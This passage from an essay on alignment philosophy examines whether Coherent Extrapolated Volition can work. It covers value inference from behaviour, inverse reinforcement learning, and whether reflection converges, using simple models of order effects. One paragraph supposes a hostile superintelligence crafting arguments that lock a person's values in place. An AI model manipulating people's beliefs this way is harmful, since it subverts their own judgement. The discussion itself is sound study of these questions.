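Fred's behavior is also consistent with the exact opposite of what he wants. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward and then does what *p* would do with the result. Giving −*p* the reversed reward −*R* cancels the reversal, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The reversed pair therefore fits Fred's behavior whenever the original pair does, and it needs only a few more characters of code.

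Armstrong and Mindermann also give a plausible argument, though not a proof, that the sensible account of a person is more complex than these odd pairs. A sensible account would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to settle what counts as rational, even though judgements about this differ between cultures and within one person over time. The reversal result does not depend on this argument, because even if the sensible pair were as simple as any other, its opposite would be about as simple.

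The theorem has a technical loophole because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct account of Fred, but they would need to know the correct account already. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, and find that similar tricks work against these measures.

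This shows that observers cannot work out people's values from behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations alone, however much behaviour they observe, but it does not show that people lack values.

### Doing better than a copy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an AI would need to improve on human choices. In his "easy goal inference problem", the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks the problem remains wide open even with these advantages.

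Even a perfectly accurate model of Fred would only reproduce his choice of box A, so improving a model in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate, is not enough for the AI to serve him better than he serves himself. The AI also needs a model of his mistakes to determine which of his actions to imitate and which to discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" and doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing their behaviour in full.

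The table would contain Fred's choices before and after he learns where the diamond is. Nearly everyone would trust the later choice, because Fred knows more when he makes it. But the table would also record what he chooses when drunk, when in love, after a year of philosophy seminars, and after a year of propaganda, and it wouldn't mark which of these choices are mistakes.

Christiano accepts that the approach works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple account of their mistakes is roughly right. He doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that a principled search for what the brain is optimising would most likely return something like reproductive success, which nobody wants the AI to pursue. Cognitive scientists might one day solve the problem, but he thinks they are more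 likely to find that the question was not well defined.

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, goes further in a sequence of posts called "Reducing Goodhart". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. A school that teaches only the questions on a test, for example, raises scores but makes education worse. Researchers who apply the law to AI usually imagine that people have some true values and that the AI pursues an imperfect measure of them. Steiner denies that people have any such values. He calls extracting values from a human "a theory-laden act of inference", because someone has to decide which atoms belong to the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times.

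A reader replied that these points show only that a person's values are hard to infer, not that no good account of them exists. This is partly fair, since doctors also need a theory to diagnose an illness, and some diagnoses are still better than others. But a doctor can check a diagnosis by seeing whether the patient recovers, whereas if two accounts of Fred's values both predict everything he does, nothing he does later will show which is right.

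In *Goodhart*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner urges researchers to find a way for AI to learn values without assuming that there are true values to find. He asks anyone with a favourite method of detecting values to explain how it models people, justify that choice, and compare it with reasonable alternatives.

### Assuming a model of error

Armstrong and Mindermann's own remedy is to give the AI "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people work out one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. One such assumption might be that people usually take what they want when they can see it, which would rule out an anti-rational Fred.

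Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, have always needed assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000 to choose the reward under which the person's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. Researchers have since often assumed that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to *e*^(*β*·value), where a higher *β* means a more reliable chooser.

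This assumption handles random slips well but systematic errors badly. Suppose box B is worth 1 more to Fred than box A, and *β* is 2. The formula gives him a 12% chance of choosing A. If a false belief leads him to choose A ten times in a row, the formula gives that run a probability of less than one in a billion, so an AI relying on it would infer that he likes box A.

Recent work relaxes the assumption but does not remove it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and finds that the learned reward carries over to new settings only about as well as the person's own behaviour would. It also shows that a chooser's reliability and the size of the reward affect behaviour only through their product. A reliable chooser (*β* = 2) who values box B at 1 more than box A therefore behaves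 like a careless one (*β* = 1) who values it at 2 more. In CEV, Yudkowsky wants the AI to weigh how strong people's wishes are, but even if everyone fitted the formula, their choices would not show whose wishes were stronger.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when someone does not choose in the way the researchers assumed, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. A definite answer is therefore not evidence that the assumption was right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that the person's way of choosing stays fixed, and studies someone who is still learning. It assumes less rationality than noisy optimality does, but it still has to assume something about how the person learns.

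These methods are useful for the narrow tasks Christiano had in mind. For CEV, however, someone would have to write down assumptions about what counts as an error in religion, politics and love, and people disagree about this in all three areas.

### Taking people's word for it

An obvious alternative is to ask the person. Fred can say that he thought the diamond was in box A, and most people would believe him. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes this approach. It learns from a person's demonstrations of a task, and accounts for the fact that people attend to some features of the task more reliably than to others. It then describes in plain language the preferences it has inferred, which prompts the person to give more demonstrations where the first ones gave too little information.

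In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, believing Fred is itself an assumption about his planner, namely that he reports his own errors accurately. This assumption is often reasonable, and it carries little risk when Fred would recognise the mistake at once. It is less reliable for errors that people cannot see in themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that even the order of questions changes how they judge their own values. They also describe a study in which some participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after researchers argued with them. An AI that relied on people's own judgments would have to decide whether to use the ones they gave before or after such an argument.

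Dai's number theorist shows another limit. The slave does all the talking and is honest, but it normally does not notice what the master is doing. If asked about the agent's motives, it would answer sincerely but leave out the master's.

### Looking at the mechanism

Yudkowsky's AI could read people's minds, so it would not have to rely on what they do and say. In his story about Fred's plan to kill Steve, the AI finds the hatred by looking in Fred's mind. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a person's inner workings can reveal what their behaviour does not, and give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats any hand Bob could have except four tens. Bob is betting with great confidence, and Alice calls rather than folding.

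Alice may call because she wants to win money and has calculated from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two motives give her exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same call. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who reads the code can tell which motive each program represents.

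The reader of the code, however, relies on the names of its variables. If the programmer had labelled them at random, the reader would first have to work out which one stood for Alice's chance of winning. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. A brain has no labels at all, so an AI would have to discover which patterns of activity represent winning, Bob or money. Inspecting the mechanism can separate cases that look identical in behaviour, but the AI, like Laplace's demon, would still need a theory of what a want looks like in a brain.

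Armstrong has proposed such a theory in a research agenda, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He locates preferences in the small mental models people use to compare options. Someone going to the cinema, for instance, may picture the evening with and without a friend and judge it better with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it covers only a small part of the world and leaves everything else fixed. The AI would find more of these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions designed to change the person as little as possible.

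The AI would then weight these preferences by their intensity, extend them to new situations, and combine them into a single utility function. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, by a sympathetic reader, the AI starts with the person's highest-level meta-preferences and works down, updating its procedure after each level. Where the person has no strong view about how to combine two preferences, Armstrong supplies a default so that the process always reaches an answer.

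Armstrong's treatment of mistaken beliefs bears directly on Loynd's objection. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected. Armstrong's AI would keep the wishes for happiness and respect, and steer them away from the relationship. It corrects only that mistaken belief. Many people would accept that verdict, but someone in love might say that they wanted this person, not happiness in general. The AI could count that wish too, and whether it should prevail over the others depends on the weight given to each.

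Armstrong's agenda gets further than the other replies because it specifies where to look for preferences and what to do when they conflict, but it is far from complete. One reader valued conscious beings having good experiences, but had no idea how to extend that preference to unfamiliar physical systems, since nobody knows how to tell which of them are conscious. Armstrong classed this as a symbol grounding problem and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. He estimated the chance that his approach would lead to a safe AI at somewhat more than 10%.

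He also acknowledges how much the result depends on the designers. He regards locating preferences in mental models as a choice that the facts do not require, and he aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. If reasonable changes to the procedure led to disaster, he would take that as a sign that the whole approach had failed. Another reader observed that once the designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, the AI has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a person's utility function rather than learning it.

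## Whether reflection would settle anywhere stable

Even if the designers of an AI found an acceptable way to separate Clara's values from her mistakes, the AI would still have to work out where years of reflection would take her. This has a definite answer only if her reflection eventually settles, and settles on the same values whichever route it takes and despite small disturbances along the way.

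Reflection might lead a person to the same stable values wherever they started. It might instead lead to values that withstand small disturbances but depend on the starting point, or to values that settle but shift with each small disturbance. Or it might never settle at all. Critics of CEV suspect that human reflection is closer to one of the last three patterns.

### Marcello's objection

This doubt goes back to the discussion of Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008). Yudkowsky argues that people use "right" to mean the output of a huge computation that they carry out every day but could never write down. The computation includes the arguments that would change their minds, so their present moral opinions only approximate what they would believe if they knew every fact and had a million years to think. He describes the computation as stable, "more or less".

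A commenter called Marcello doubted that the extrapolation would be coherent even for one person, because human morality is "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic". God-shatter is Yudkowsky's word for the many separate drives that evolution left in people. Peano arithmetic is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the order in which a mathematician proves its theorems doesn't affect which ones are provable. Marcello suspected that the moral arguments people came to trust, by contrast, might depend on the order in which they heard them or their mood at the time.

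Marcello also pointed out that a conflict between parts of the brain sometimes decides how a person resolves a moral dilemma. If the outcome depends on whether the person has just had coffee, knowing it doesn't tell an AI which side to follow. Marcello then asked what the AI should do if reflection has several basins of attraction, or none. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends in the same place, like the slopes around one hollow of the egg box.

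Other commenters considered the possibility that there are no basins. One said that biases make people diverge as they hear more of the same arguments, and that a brain given endless arguments might be like a program that crashes on endless input. Unlimited memory would not help, this commenter argued, because it would turn the person into someone else. Another noted that nobody has reflected on this scale. We can imagine only short extrapolations, perhaps of fewer than a thousand steps. Those seem to settle, but that may be little evidence about longer ones.

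Marcello described something that could happen and gave no evidence that it would. A small model shows what it depends on.

### Two ways to revise a value

Suppose Clara gives honesty a weight of 0.5 when it conflicts with kindness, where 1 means honesty always wins and 0 means kindness always does. An argument for honesty moves her weight halfway to 1, and an argument for kindness moves it halfway to 0. If she hears the argument for honesty first, her weight rises to 0.75, then the argument for kindness lowers it to 0.375, so she ends up favouring kindness. If she hears the same arguments in the opposite order, her weight falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so she ends up favouring honesty.

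Hearing the arguments again doesn't make her weight settle. Let *x* be her weight just after she hears the argument for kindness. The next two hearings take it to (*x* + 1)/2 and then to (*x* + 1)/4, which equals *x* only if *x* is 1/3. If the arguments alternate forever, her weight approaches a cycle between 1/3 just after the argument for kindness and 2/3 just after the other, so the argument she heard last has the advantage. If she hears each argument five times, her weight can end as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.97, depending on the order.

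Yet early accidents have little lasting effect on her. If a bad mood lowers her weight by 0.1, each later hearing halves the difference, leaving about 0.0001 after ten. Her reflection never settles, even though the effect of any disturbance soon fades.

Now suppose that Clara keeps a running average instead. Her starting weight of 0.5 counts as one entry, each hearing of the argument for honesty adds an entry of 1, and each hearing of the argument for kindness adds an entry of 0. If *k* of her *n* hearings were for honesty, her weight is (0.5 + *k*)/(*n* + 1). Hearing each argument once now gives 0.5 in either order, and with endless alternation her weight converges to 0.5. Under both rules, the first argument she hears moves her weight to 0.75 or 0.25, so someone who watched her respond to a single argument could not tell whether she would eventually settle.

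Averaging does not guarantee stability either. If she hears the argument for honesty once, then the one for kindness twice, then the one for honesty four times and so on, doubling each time, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Even when the average settles, the result depends on how often she hears each argument. If she keeps hearing both, but hears the one for honesty twice as often, she ends at 2/3. Averaging also makes her harder to teach, because after a thousand hearings a new argument can move her by no more than about a thousandth, however good it is.

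So whether Clara's values settle depends on how she revises them as well as on the arguments. The AI cannot choose the more convenient rule for her, because how she responds to arguments is part of what it is supposed to extrapolate. Real people surely follow neither rule exactly.

### Stable endpoints that nobody should trust

Wei Dai shared Marcello's concern. When Yudkowsky replied that an AI should act only where coherence exists, Dai asked why anyone should expect to find any. He asked what fraction of all possible computations give the same answer whatever the order of their inputs, and why human morality should belong to that fraction. This argument is weak because evolution and upbringing did not pick human values at random from all possible computations. Many natural processes also reach the same end state by different routes, as the marble in the bowl does.

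Dai had a better argument. Suppose a hostile superintelligence could craft an argument that made a person adopt some morality and then ignore every argument against it, and could make someone else adopt a different morality in the same way. In the model, such an argument would set Clara's weight to 1 and prevent any further change. Her reflection would then be stable against any disturbance, but where it settled would depend entirely on which argument she heard first.

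Someone objected that most people would not want to be turned into paperclips. Dai replied that they have not yet heard the argument that would make them want it. He thinks humans, who invented all the moral arguments so far, are not very inventive, yet there is already a Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. He also considered that most paths of reflection might lead to the same values. Because nobody designed human minds to hear every possible moral argument, those values might be accidental, and horrifying by our present standards.

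A defender could reply that a well-designed AI would not look for such arguments. But if the extrapolation covers every argument that could move a person, as Yudkowsky's essay suggests, the AI needs a reason to leave these out. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's post *CEV*, one participant suggests a way to identify self-protecting desires, such as a heroin addict's craving. The AI would ask whether an earlier version of the person would have wanted the desire removed, and whether the person would be glad afterwards that it was gone.

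Clara's fixed weight would probably fail this test, but so might some changes that people value. A young man who despises family life may later become a devoted father. His younger self might have wanted that devotion removed, and if it were removed, the older man might be glad of his free evenings. The test can give the AI reason to doubt a stable value, but it cannot show on its own that the value is a mistake.

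### Different lives

Dai later extended the point from arguments to experience in general. He was responding to a proposal to learn people's values by placing them in virtual environments, with false memories of how they got there, and observing what they do. He objected that a person given different life experiences would become a different person with different values. Rohin Shah, the AI researcher whose post Dai was discussing, agreed that anyone who believes this has a good reason to think the search for a person's true utility function is doomed.

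Yudkowsky had suggested a partial remedy in the 2008 discussion. A commenter asked whether CEV would show that a father whose people practise female genital cutting does not want it for his daughter. Yudkowsky answered that the father should at least know the lives she would lead with and without it, as though he had lived them himself. When someone else noted that the women who do the cutting have often undergone it, the reply was that these women know only one of the two lives.

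The remedy works well for a choice between two lives, since the judgment of someone who knows both no longer depends on which one they happened to have. It is harder to apply to a whole upbringing, because Clara could have lived a huge number of lives and the AI would have to choose which of them she should know about. Remembering ten other lives would also be a drastic experience, and by Dai's argument it would make her a different person again.

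### Progress and drift

Alexander Kruel, in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who studies the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. The hunter might have become the scientist under different circumstances, and Kruel denies that either set of values is what the hunter "really" wants. Learning also changes goals it was only meant to serve. Someone who takes up rational thinking to hunt better may end up wanting to abolish poverty in a distant country. Kruel asks how much of this new wish comes from the old goals and how much is a side effect of the thinking.

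One commenter replied that many of these goals are only means to others. The scientist may study the puzzle for interest or status, which a hunter might also want. But this reply works only if we can tell which of a person's goals are the basic ones.

Kruel also says that small perturbations can change people's values considerably. His main example doesn't support this, because turning a forager into a computer scientist is an enormous change. Another commenter pointed out that dependence on many parameters "is not chaos" and only means that there are more cases to work through. Bread depends on the flour, yeast, heat and time, yet bakers produce much the same loaf every day. Kruel's example is a reason to expect values to depend on a person's history, but not to expect small events to change them considerably.

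If values do change with history, the changes could be progress or only drift. In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it recounts one justification for CEV, which was that extrapolating from Archimedes and from a 21st-century American should give similar results. This seems to assume that changes in human values are mostly progress, and cousin_it asks what evidence there is for that, apart from the fact that modern values look good by their own standards. A commenter replied that people use many of the same methods for moral questions as for factual ones, and that their factual answers have improved dramatically. The commenter thought that a mixture of progress and drift would still be an improvement. Another worried that drift could eventually reverse a person's goals unless something suppresses it.

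Reflection could steadily improve some values while others only drift. Suppose each step of reflection improves a value by 0.01 and also shifts it by 0.1 in a random direction. After *n* steps, the improvement is 0.01*n*, while the random shifts typically add up to a drift of about 0.1√*n*. The two are equal after 100 steps, but after 10,000 the improvement is 100 and the drift only about 10. If reflection doesn't improve a value, only the drift remains. A preference that starts at a strength of 1 then has about a one in six chance of being reversed after 100 steps, and nearly an even chance after 10,000.

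Another commenter on cousin_it's post asked why an AI would need people's values as inputs if starting from Archimedes, a murderer or a chimpanzee would lead to similar results. A procedure can be too insensitive to its starting point. An extrapolation of Clara should depend on who she is but not on accidents in how it proceeds. The examples from Dai and Kruel make this distinction hard to draw, because some of the accidents in Clara's past helped make her who she is.

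### What the designers build in

Alex Flint, a writer on AI alignment, describes an extrapolation that would be stable but worthless. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a house and plans how to clean its floors. If its designers gave it a floor plan of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it might clean the whole Earth. No route or disturbance would change its goal, because nothing it learns affects that goal. Flint doubts that this counts as becoming wiser. A person who has always followed local customs can come to see that customs matter less than they thought, rather than just getting better at conforming. But goals that can change like this can also change in different ways on different routes. CEV therefore relies on the same openness to change that makes Marcello's objection possible.

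In another of Flint's examples, AI researchers live in a society that takes astrology for established fact. They design the simulated world where people will reflect so that the planets govern lives there, as they believe happens in reality. Someone who spent aeons in this world would conclude that astrology was true. Every other simulated person could reach the same conclusion, whatever their mood and whatever order they heard the arguments in. Comparing many simulations can therefore reveal path dependence but not an error that they all share.

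Flint's researchers are unusually careless, because an AI that learned from its own observations might notice that planets do not predict people's lives. But even a careful AI needs some assumptions to learn, and Flint worries that these could contain an error too basic for anyone to notice.

The designers could not judge the result by their own reaction either, because a much wiser person's conclusions might seem strange to them. A commenter on the post by cousin_it imagines an AI announcing that people would want to walk around with watermelons on their feet if they thought about it long enough. The commenter asks how anyone could tell whether this was humanity's extrapolated volition or a bug.

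### Correcting for the order of arguments

One LessWrong commenter thinks Marcello's objection no longer applies once people learn about order effects, which CEV would tell them about. Most people don't like having values that depend on the order in which they heard arguments, so the commenter expects them to keep reflecting until they find values that don't. The commenter calls this a hypothesis.

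Suppose Clara tests this and learns that whichever argument she hears last has the advantage. She could work out the view she would reach after hearing the arguments in each order and average the results, switch to the running average, or give neither argument any weight. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) defends the last kind of response for cases where false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. In those cases, the fact that an argument is convincing is no evidence that it is right, so the sensible response is to keep one's earlier opinion.

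| Clara's method | Final weight if she starts at 0.5 | Final weight if she starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, honesty first | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| No correction, kindness first | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| Average the results of both orders | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| Keep a running average | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ignore both arguments | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each correction removes the effect of order. All three agree if Clara starts at 0.5, but only because the two arguments are then equally far from her opinion. If she starts at 0.8, they give three different answers. If she would tell a friend an unwelcome truth only at a weight of 0.6 or more, then whether she tells it depends on which correction she uses.

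Her choice of correction may be path-dependent too. If she first learns to ignore arguments that she cannot evaluate, she may also ignore the argument for averaging. But the dependence can shrink at each stage. When Clara started at 0.8, the order of the arguments made a difference of 0.25, but the choice between the two kinds of averaging makes a difference of only 0.025. If she takes both kinds seriously, further reflection might reduce the gap to almost nothing. Ignoring the arguments is the exception, because it keeps her at 0.8 and so gives up extrapolation on this question. Slate Star Codex recommends ignoring them only in some cases, and Clara would need to decide which ones.

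The reply also assumes that people would want to make a correction. In the discussion of cousin_it's post, one commenter pointed out that many religious people know they would worship a different god if they had been swapped at birth, and that knowing this doesn't weaken their faith. Another thought that such understanding does change people's values, at least in universalist religions such as Christianity, but that few people have it. Marcello's objection is therefore much weaker for people who treat order effects as errors, but not for those who accept the history that shaped them.

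It also matters when Clara learns about order effects, because she never will if she first hears an argument that makes her stop listening. Few people would object if the AI told her about them at the start, but the designers would then have made one more choice about how her reflection proceeds.

### Stopping before the paths divide

Clara may not need to reach a final endpoint if the early part of her reflection is stable enough. In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, one participant guessed that extrapolation would be fairly stable for moderate improvements, such as a mind twice as smart as a human's, thinking for ten times as long with ten times as much information. If the improvements grew without limit, extrapolation might have no single endpoint. The participant compared this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows in its floor. On this view, the AI should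 extrapolate only moderately and treat CEV as a signpost.

A valley's overall shape doesn't guarantee that two people walking down into it will end up close together. Suppose the height of the ground at position *x* is *x*² − *a*·cos(20π*x*), where *x*² gives the wide valley and *a* sets the height of the ripples. Two people start at −5 and 4, and each walks downhill until they reach a hollow. If *a* is 0.01, the valley has seven hollows close to its centre, and the walkers stop less than 0.6 apart. If *a* is 0.1, it has about sixty, and they stop about 6 apart. In both cases the ripples would be hard to see from the starting points, where the ground is at a height of 16 or more.

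Armstrong's *CEV* gives a reason to expect people to differ more as extrapolation goes further. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their ideologies have little bearing on whether they are polite or kind in everyday life, and rather more on how they vote and which charities they support. If they could redesign the universe, their ideologies would matter most, and each one's paradise would be hell for the others. Armstrong concludes, "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." He would rather find what people agree on first and then extrapolate. Reversing the order could change the result, so CEV's procedure may be path-dependent.

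A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the extrapolated people would expect the same consequences as the AI and would judge concrete situations as if they were living in them, which would remove most of the abstract thinking that divides them. He said he had not stated the issue explicitly when he proposed CEV, and was still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges. Another participant argued that everyday life makes people's behaviour similar, but not necessarily their values. If so, imagining concrete situations might not make their values more alike.

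Armstrong is writing about agreement between people, but his point also supports stopping early with one person. The consequences of everyday choices can correct Clara's ideals, but nothing corrects her picture of a perfect universe while it exists only in her mind. The AI could run many extrapolations of her and stop on each question when they begin to diverge. The stopping point would then depend on something the AI can observe, though it would still miss errors shared by all the runs.

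The participant who compared extrapolation to a valley also suggested settling conflicts within human values by choosing whatever increases evolutionary fitness. But the participant did not want this to lead to rapid population growth, except by spreading through space. This limit shows that the participant would overrule fitness when it conflicted with other values, so fitness cannot settle every conflict.

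Stopping the extrapolation early also limits what the AI can learn. A short extrapolation would be enough for many choices that people could make well with a little more time and information. But if the possible selves of Fred the hunter-gatherer diverged during his years of study, the AI would have to stop before he reached an answer, unless its designers were willing to accept any of several answers.

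## The defence: act where coherence exists and accept more than one good outcome

Defenders of CEV agree that Clara's reflection could end in different places and that some of her values might never settle, but they deny that CEV needs her to settle on everything. Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that an AI should act only where coherence exists. He has also said that where reflection could lead to several stable outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose one itself. On this view, an inconsistency in Clara's values removes one question on which an AI could act for her but doesn't refute CEV, and what matters is how many questions remain.

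### Vetoes, open choices and safe failure

Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rules, an extrapolated wish counts for less if it is unpredictable, contradicts itself, or is remote from the present person. These defects weaken a wish to bring something about more than a wish to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, and nobody today could understand why. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering towards one narrow outcome gives up nearly every other future, far more than ruling one out does.

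Yudkowsky set no thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. An AI simulates Clara's reflection 1,000 times, varying her mood, the people she talks to, and the order in which she hears arguments. In 990 runs she rejects a future in which the government edits people's memories. In 540 she favours letting parents choose their children's temperament, and in the other 460 she rejects it. The AI prevents an outcome if at least 60% of the runs reject it, and brings one about if at least 95% favour it. It therefore blocks the memory editing. It leaves people to decide the policy on temperament themselves, because 54% support is too low for the AI to introduce it and 46% opposition is too low for the AI to prevent it.

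An AI that followed simple majorities would have imposed the policy on temperament. But 81 more runs in which Clara opposed it would have reversed that majority, and a slightly different choice of simulations could easily have included them. The veto depends much less on that choice. The rejection of memory editing would fall below 60% only if the designers added more than 650 runs and Clara accepted it in every one. The thresholds don't remove path dependence, but they limit the AI to conclusions that would hold even if the choice of simulations changed considerably.

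When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky's young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". He expects a similar result if no machine can predict human moral judgments, or if people turn out not to want a mere machine to predict them.

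So whether extrapolation gives no answer or almost any answer, the AI does not act. This makes an incoherent target less dangerous but no more useful, since an AI that always shuts down helps nobody. The safeguard also works only if failure makes the simulations disagree. If they all shared an error, as in Flint's astrology example, the AI would confidently act on it.

Yudkowsky says he found fault with some of these rules within two days. If changing the AI's procedure requires near-unanimity, humanity may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, and people can hardly remove a rule requiring compromise if they must first compromise on how to remove it. He therefore thought a strong enough win might have to allow an outright rewrite of the procedure. He came to see the rules about coherence and influence as features humanity might choose for a pleasant world, and would include them in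 the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct later changes.

This weakens the defence, because in Clara's case it relies mainly on the gap between the two thresholds, and the revised AI might start without that gap. But Yudkowsky kept the ban on forcing an answer. In the questions and answers at the end of the essay, he accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and forbids the designers to get a result by answering some other question instead.

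### What caution costs

A future involves many choices, and broad agreement on each does not guarantee broad agreement on the whole. Suppose the AI asks the simulated Claras twenty questions about how a society should work, and 95% give the same answer to each. If their disagreements are independent, only about 36% (0.95²⁰) accept all twenty answers, so the whole plan falls far short of the 95% test that each part passes.

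The shortfall depends on who disagrees with what. If the same 50 Claras dissent every time, the other 950 accept the whole plan, but if each of the 1,000 dissents exactly once, nobody does. Many of them might still be content with a society that gets nineteen things out of twenty right, unless the one it gets wrong makes them object to others as well. For example, someone who accepts strict local laws because she expects to be free to move away will object to the laws too if she loses that freedom.

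A high threshold does protect the AI from acting in circles. Suppose the Claras split into equal thirds, which rank pizza toppings from best to worst as follows: onion, pineapple, mushroom; pineapple, mushroom, onion; and mushroom, onion, pineapple. Each Clara is consistent, but two-thirds of them prefer onion to pineapple, two-thirds prefer pineapple to mushroom, and two-thirds prefer mushroom to onion. An AI that acted on 60% agreement would follow this cycle. At 95%, a cycle would need at least twenty options, because every consistent Clara rejects at least one comparison in any cycle, and no more than 5% of them can reject each comparison.

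The low threshold for vetoes can cause a different problem. If there are three ways to organise something and a different third of the Claras accepts each one, two-thirds reject each option and the AI vetoes all three. One of those options may be leaving things as they are, so the AI needs a default that no veto can remove. Doing nothing is a poor default in a crisis, but Yudkowsky guesses that people's extrapolated wishes are more likely to converge when the need for action is more obvious. He describes CEV's likely role as emergency first aid for civilisation. In that role, CEV would do less than its definition suggests, but it would also need much less agreement about the distant future.

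Yudkowsky also expects people's wishes to agree more than they seem to. Some quarrels rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side in a conflict wants to harm the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add together. Such agreement is plausible for basic goods such as safety and health. But people who wish each other well can still disagree about what a good life is, and learning more can show them that a vague ideal they shared meant different things to each.

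If the AI still finds no coherence, Yudkowsky would let it try another plausible definition of "want", such as one that extrapolates further or performs the steps in a different order. The AI must choose from a very small set of these alternatives, judge them only by whether they cohere, and stop at one that is good enough. A person he calls the Last Judge then looks at the result and answers only yes or no.

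The set of procedures must be small because a long search would eventually find agreement by luck. If each bad procedure has a 5% chance of looking coherent, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% with two procedures and about 64% with twenty. One LessWrong writer noted that correcting facts, reflecting, and combining people's wishes can come in six orders, not counting ways to interleave them. Trying all six would raise the chance of a false success to about 26%.

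### Coherence as a matter of degree

In the 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a defender of CEV complained that a critic was treating coherence as all or nothing. No real mind can be completely coherent in the technical sense, because it would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. But someone who notices that they could be money-pumped, and changes so that it cannot happen again, has become more coherent. The defender could not give a formal measure of degrees of coherence, but expected CEV to make people's values more coherent overall, though not completely so. The critic answered that the all-or-nothing definition was at least mathematically clear, and found the idea of degrees much more confusing.

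In simple cases, it is easy to measure how coherent someone's preferences are. Suppose Clara compares ten meals two at a time and always prefers one of the two. The meals form 120 groups of three, and her preferences in each group form either a ranking or a cycle. If she chose by tossing a coin, about 30 of the groups would be cycles. If she has eight cycles before reflecting and two afterwards, her preferences have become more orderly, although no ranking of all ten meals fits them yet. Different scales can disagree, though. Someone with ten cycles that cost a penny each is less coherent than someone with a single $1,000 cycle if we count cycles, but more coherent if we count the money lost.

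Another participant proposed measuring coherence relative to an observer. If you can't find a series of trades that drains someone's resources, that person is, from your standpoint, at least as coherent as you are. Humans are more coherent than mice, and the participant argued that there must be some path from less coherent things to more coherent ones, because the universe did not begin with coherent minds. This is a good reason to think that coherence can increase, but there may be many such paths, leading to different outcomes.

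Reflection could make every simulated Clara perfectly coherent, yet they could still disagree completely. Three simulated copies of the pizza eater with cyclic preferences might each break the cycle at a different point and end up with consistent rankings but different favourites. The critic expected something similar for people's values as a whole, because wherever the AI stopped, it could enlarge the resulting person's mind again and arrive at an almost arbitrary set of new values. The defender is right that coherence comes in degrees, but CEV also needs the different reflections to agree.

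### Whether losing money makes agents coherent

Incoherent agents can lose money for nothing, so they have an incentive to change. This is one reason to expect reflection to raise coherence. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) develops this argument for advanced AI systems, but it applies to any creature with preferences.

Grace is answering the objection that all behaviour is coherent under some description. A creature twitching on the ground, for example, might want exactly that series of twitches. She replies that coherence also depends on what is happening inside the creature. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and we would expect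 their car to drive off eventually.

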